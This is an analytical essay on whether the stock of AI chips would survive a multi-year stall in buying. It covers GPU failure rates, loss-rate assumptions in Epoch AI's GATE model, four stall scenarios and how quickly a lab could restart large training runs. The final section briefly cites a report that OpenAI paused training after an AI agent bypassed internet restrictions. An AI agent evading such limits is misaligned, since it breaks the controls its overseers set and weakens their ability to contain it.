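Over three years, the difference between the first two rates is modest, and a restart with 76 percent of the old computing power would be much like one with 97 percent. A rate of 30 percent a year would eliminate most of the stock in that time, so it matters a great deal whether there is good evidence for that rate.

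### Where modellers got their loss rates

The 30 percent comes from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of how AI could automate work. *GATE* tracks the stock of computing power with a simple rule:

yearly change in the stock = computing power bought − 0.3 × stock

*GATE* takes its failure rate from Titan, the supercomputer with the corroding resistors. *GATE* reports that Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Dividing one by 2.8 gives a failure rate of 0.36 per year, which *GATE* rounds down to 0.3.

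That is a weak basis for a forecast about H100s. The resistor defect caused many of Titan's failures, and *GATE* itself notes that the GPUs installed in 2017 as replacements lasted much longer. Operators also didn't have to discard every GPU that failed. Titan's failures peaked at around 3.5 years, so a constant failure rate removes too many chips in their first year, and most chips in a fast-growing stock would be that young.

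*GATE* also says the 30 percent covers both obsolescence and physical decay. But the model applies it to the number of operations the stock can do in a year, and an outdated chip can do as many as before. The model already accounts for better hardware by letting each dollar buy more computing power over time. Unless owners remove the outdated chips, subtracting obsolescence from the old stock as well treats a loss of value as a loss of capacity.

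For the Nvidia series, Epoch AI assumed that lifetimes follow a bell curve with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Five years is roughly the geometric mean of 2.9 years, the figure from Titan, and nine years, the figure from all the GPU faults in the Llama 3 run. Epoch AI points out that neither kind of failure necessarily destroyed a chip, so both figures are lower bounds. Five years is therefore a cautious assumption, and there is no strong reason to think it is the most likely lifetime.

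The published numbers don't seem to follow that assumption closely either. If Volta chips had a mean life of five years, about half of their computing power should have been lost by the end of 2024, given when they were installed, but the series shows a loss of about a quarter.

None of this mattered much for Epoch AI's purpose. It repeated the calculation with mean chip lifetimes of three and nine years and found growth of 2.3-fold a year both times. The total for late 2024 changed only from 3 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²¹ operations per second. New purchases were so large that the loss rate made little difference. Once purchases stop, however, the loss rate almost entirely determines how much computing power remains, so using the 30 percent rate from *GATE* to forecast a stall applies it where it matters most and has the least support.

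Some weak evidence suggests much lower loss rates. Goedecke cites an anonymous forum comment about a university cluster that lost less than 20 percent of its GPUs in six years, which would be under 4 percent a year. I wouldn't rely on one comment, but Delta's records also suggest much lower rates.

### When chips wear out together

A constant loss rate doesn't account for chips becoming more likely to fail as they age. This matters more for this stock than for most because its chips are so close in age. In the example where every chip lasts exactly five years, the 57 percent of computing power left after four years of the stall would all disappear during the fifth.

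Real lifetimes vary, so the drop would be less sudden. The next table applies Epoch AI's bell curve to a stock that had been growing 2.3-fold a year, then repeats the calculation with a mean life of nine years.

| Assumption | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant loss of 30% a year | 74% | 41% | 22% | 17% |
| Mean life of five years | 96% | 71% | 28% | 12% |
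| Mean life of nine years | 100% | 99% | 93% | 84% |

If chips last five years on average, far more computing power survives a three-year stall than if a constant 30 percent were lost each year, but less survives a six-year stall, because losses start small and then rise sharply. Nobody has observed a large fleet of H100s through its sixth year, so the figures for long stalls could be too high or too low. The figures for stalls of one or two years are much more reliable.

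### Four kinds of stall

How the stock changes also depends on whether companies keep buying chips and whether the chips on sale keep improving. If the stock at the start of the stall is 100, purchases in the year before were 57. Suppose the stall lasts three years and chips fail at a constant rate of between 1 and 9 percent a year. For one year after the stall ends, companies spend as much on chips as they did in the year before it began.

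Computing power per dollar has risen by an average of 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. We assume that it keeps rising at this rate if chip design continues. To keep the arithmetic simple, we also assume that the first better chips arrive a year into the stall.

Suppose demand collapses and owners scrap every chip already more than two years old, which removes 19 percent of the computing power. They switch off another 41 percent and keep the remaining 40 percent running. A tenth of the switched-off chips that should otherwise still work do not restart. Chip design also stops. These proportions are invented.

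| Kind of stall | Usable capacity after three years | Old chips' share of it | Old chips' share after a year of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying continues at the old level | 315–360 | 24–27% | 15–18% |
| Buying stops, chips improve | 76–97 | 100% | 29–34% |
| Buying and chip design both stop | 76–97 | 100% | 57–63% |
| Demand collapses | 59–75, about half of it running | 100% | 51–57% |

"Old chips" are those bought before the stall.

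### If companies keep buying chips

Larger training runs could stop being worth the money while customers still want to use existing models more. Spending might then level off instead of falling, and Epoch AI notes that flat spending can still increase the stock for years. In the example, the stock more than triples in three years.

Old chips' share of the total falls to about a quarter, almost entirely because new chips are added. If electricity is scarce, owners may also remove working A100s to make room for newer chips. This would still increase total capacity, and with it the overhang, because the newer chips do more computing with the same power.

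This kind of stall allows the fastest restart, because the chips are already running in connected clusters and a lab mainly has to take them away from customers. By Gan's square-root rule, a lab whose computing power had grown with the stock could do research 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast as before. That is a substantial gain, but the growth in computing power behind it is far smaller than the hundredfold growth that Forethought discusses. Growth on that scale needs spending to keep rising steeply.

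### If buying stops but chips improve

Chip designers could keep working for a while after their AI customers stopped ordering. Nvidia already has products planned for 2028, and manufacturing advances made for phones and other computers would carry over to AI chips.

The old stock then shrinks slowly, but it matters less and less compared with what a buyer could get. After three years, one year's purchases at the old spending level would bring in

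57 × 1.49³ ≈ 187

so the new chips would have almost twice the computing power of the entire stock at the start of the stall. The result depends heavily on the yearly gain.

| Yearly gain per dollar | Gain over three years | Computing power from one year's purchases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0× | 57 |
| 30% | 2.2× | 124 |
| 49% | 3.3× | 187 |

In May 2026, Epoch AI put the historical rate at about 30 percent. The 49 percent figure covers only a few years, in which computing power per dollar hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell took over. Computing power per dollar could grow much more slowly over three years with no new generation of chips, or with chip designers who had lost most of their income. But Nvidia could also cut its prices in a slump, so that a dollar would buy more computing power without any new design.

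A restart could use the old chips on the first day, with 76 to 97 percent of their original computing power. New chips would add a larger amount over the following year, if factories could still make them. CoreWeave said in 2025 that it had cut installation time from about three months to a few weeks. But a new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, according to a study cited in *GATE*, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years, according to Epoch AI. Old sites would reduce the need for new data centres, since their buildings and power connections could take the new chips.

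### If buying and chip design both stop

If nobody made better chips during the stall, the H100s, B200s and Rubin chips in place at the start would still be the best available at the end, apart from those that had failed. Even a year after buying resumed, they would provide more than half of all computing power.

Physical wear matters most in a stall. By Gan's rule, research that restarted after three years could begin at 87 to 98 percent of its old speed. After six years, the stock might retain 94 percent of its original computing power or 12 percent, depending on which loss assumption is right. Replacing the stock could also be slow, since suppliers might have closed production lines and lost their engineers.

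Owners can get more use out of the stock by repairing servers with parts from broken ones and by keeping the most reliable machines for jobs that need thousands of chips at once. Neither would help much if the same component failed across the whole fleet, as happened on Titan.

### If demand collapses and owners switch chips off

In this case, the capacity in use can drop within weeks, but existing capacity drops much more slowly. How much capacity a restart could recover depends on whether owners leave the chips in place, store them, sell them or scrap them.

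Owners would usually scrap the oldest chips first, and those hold little of the computing power. Based on the late-2024 figure, all Ampere chips together equal about 830,000 H100s, or 4 percent of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. By late 2026 their share was probably below 2 percent, so scrapping every A100 would barely change the overhang. Reducing it substantially would take a slump deep enough to make owners scrap Blackwell chips, which would be worth keeping even at quite low rents.

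In the example, 31 to 39 percent of the original computing power is still running after three years, and switched-off chips would add another 28 to 36 percent once staff had tested and repaired them. The restart would be slower than after any other kind of three-year stall considered here, and slower still if the owners had given up their power connections or sold the chips in small lots.

### What a restart could do with the survivors

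A restart needs chips that one organisation can direct. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceX's AI lab 0.6 million. Together they had about 6 million, probably less than half of the worldwide total in operation.

OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, so turning away every customer would at most have doubled its research capacity. A larger increase would have required renting chips from other companies. That might have taken only a few negotiations, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time, according to Epoch AI.

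Even a badly depleted cluster could train a large AI model in under a month. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, one of the largest runs it has documented, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40 percent of its rated 16-bit speed, Colossus 2 could repeat that run in about 10 days. It would need 13 days with 76 percent of its chips left, and 24 days with 41 percent. This assumes that the surviving chips still work as one cluster, which may be harder to preserve than the chips themselves.

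### Does obsolescence drain the overhang?

Few writers have argued directly about whether an overhang would erode in a stall. The claim that it would erode appears mostly as part of a different argument, which Goedecke describes and rejects. That argument holds that when investors stop paying for AI, the existing machines will soon be obsolete, nobody will be able to afford new ones, and running AI will become too expensive.

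The two halves of this argument are hard to reconcile. A working chip becomes obsolete when someone buys a better one to take over its work. If nobody can buy the better chip, nothing replaces the old one.

A stronger version of this argument is that most of the stock would date from the last two years of the boom, so most of it could wear out within the same few years, when owners had no money for repairs. Meanwhile, chips would keep improving, so the old ones would be a minor part of any serious restart. If so, a sudden jump from idle hardware would no longer be a concern after five or six years.

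The first half of that is right if chips have a mean life of about five years, which is unproven. The second half supports a different conclusion, because old chips become a minor part of the restart only because new ones offer much more computing power for the same money. The faster chips become obsolete, the larger the jump a determined buyer could make, though it would take a year or more instead of weeks. Obsolescence can reduce the danger of a surprise restart, since big chip orders are hard to hide, but it doesn't limit how far the restart could go.

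Goedecke, by contrast, expects that data centres short of money would keep running their B300s, H100s and even A100s profitably for six years or longer. His argument depends on customers paying more than the running costs, which he thinks they already do, leaving out the cost of training.

Running costs are small compared with the cost of the chips. Early in 2026, Epoch AI described a stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At full load, these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, or about twice that with servers and cooling included. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost around $14 billion a year, about 2 percent of what four companies expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. Space and staff would add to this, but even a much smaller AI industry could afford to keep many of the chips running.

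Goedecke also compares the present boom with American railways. About a third of the railway companies went bankrupt after the crash of 1873, and the survivors bought the lines cheaply and used them for the next hundred years. Bankruptcy can also move chips to new owners. But a railway line stays in one piece and lasts for decades with maintenance, whereas a creditor can sell a cluster in parts, and no one expects an H100 to last as long as those lines did.

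The evidence clearly favors the view that the hardware would survive a stall of up to about three years. The stock is young, failures seem rare, and a shortage of money removes the usual reason for replacing working machines. For a stall of six years or more, there is too little evidence on wear to say whether the hardware would survive.

### Better algorithms on old chips

Counting chips also understates what an old stock could do, because algorithms can improve even when the hardware does not. In *GATE*, better software raises the output of every installed chip, while better hardware helps only new purchases.

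*GATE* cites studies that found the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, each chip could do 4.8 to 16 times as much of the same work after three years. If 41 percent of the chips were left by then, they could do 1.9 to 6.5 times as much work as the full stock could at the start. Software has to improve by only 35 percent a year to offset *GATE*'s 30 percent annual loss rate, and by about 9 percent a year to offset a 9 percent rate.

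A stall might well slow this progress. Researchers need computing power for experiments, labs would have less money to pay them, and the stall might have happened because good ideas had run out. Some improvements also need hardware features that old chips lack. But efficiency gains are especially useful to old chips when they produce smaller models, which fit more easily into an A100's memory. Epoch AI expects small, cheap models to catch up quickly with today's best ones.

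### The training pauses of 2026

The pauses so far have been far too short for any of these losses to matter. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

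At a loss rate of 9 percent a year, a stock of chips loses about a third of one percent in two weeks. A stock growing 2.6-fold a year gains almost 4 percent in the same time. OpenAI started a wider pause in September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). During a six-month pause, the stock would lose about 4 percent of its chips at the same loss rate, and deliveries would make up for that many times over if they continued.
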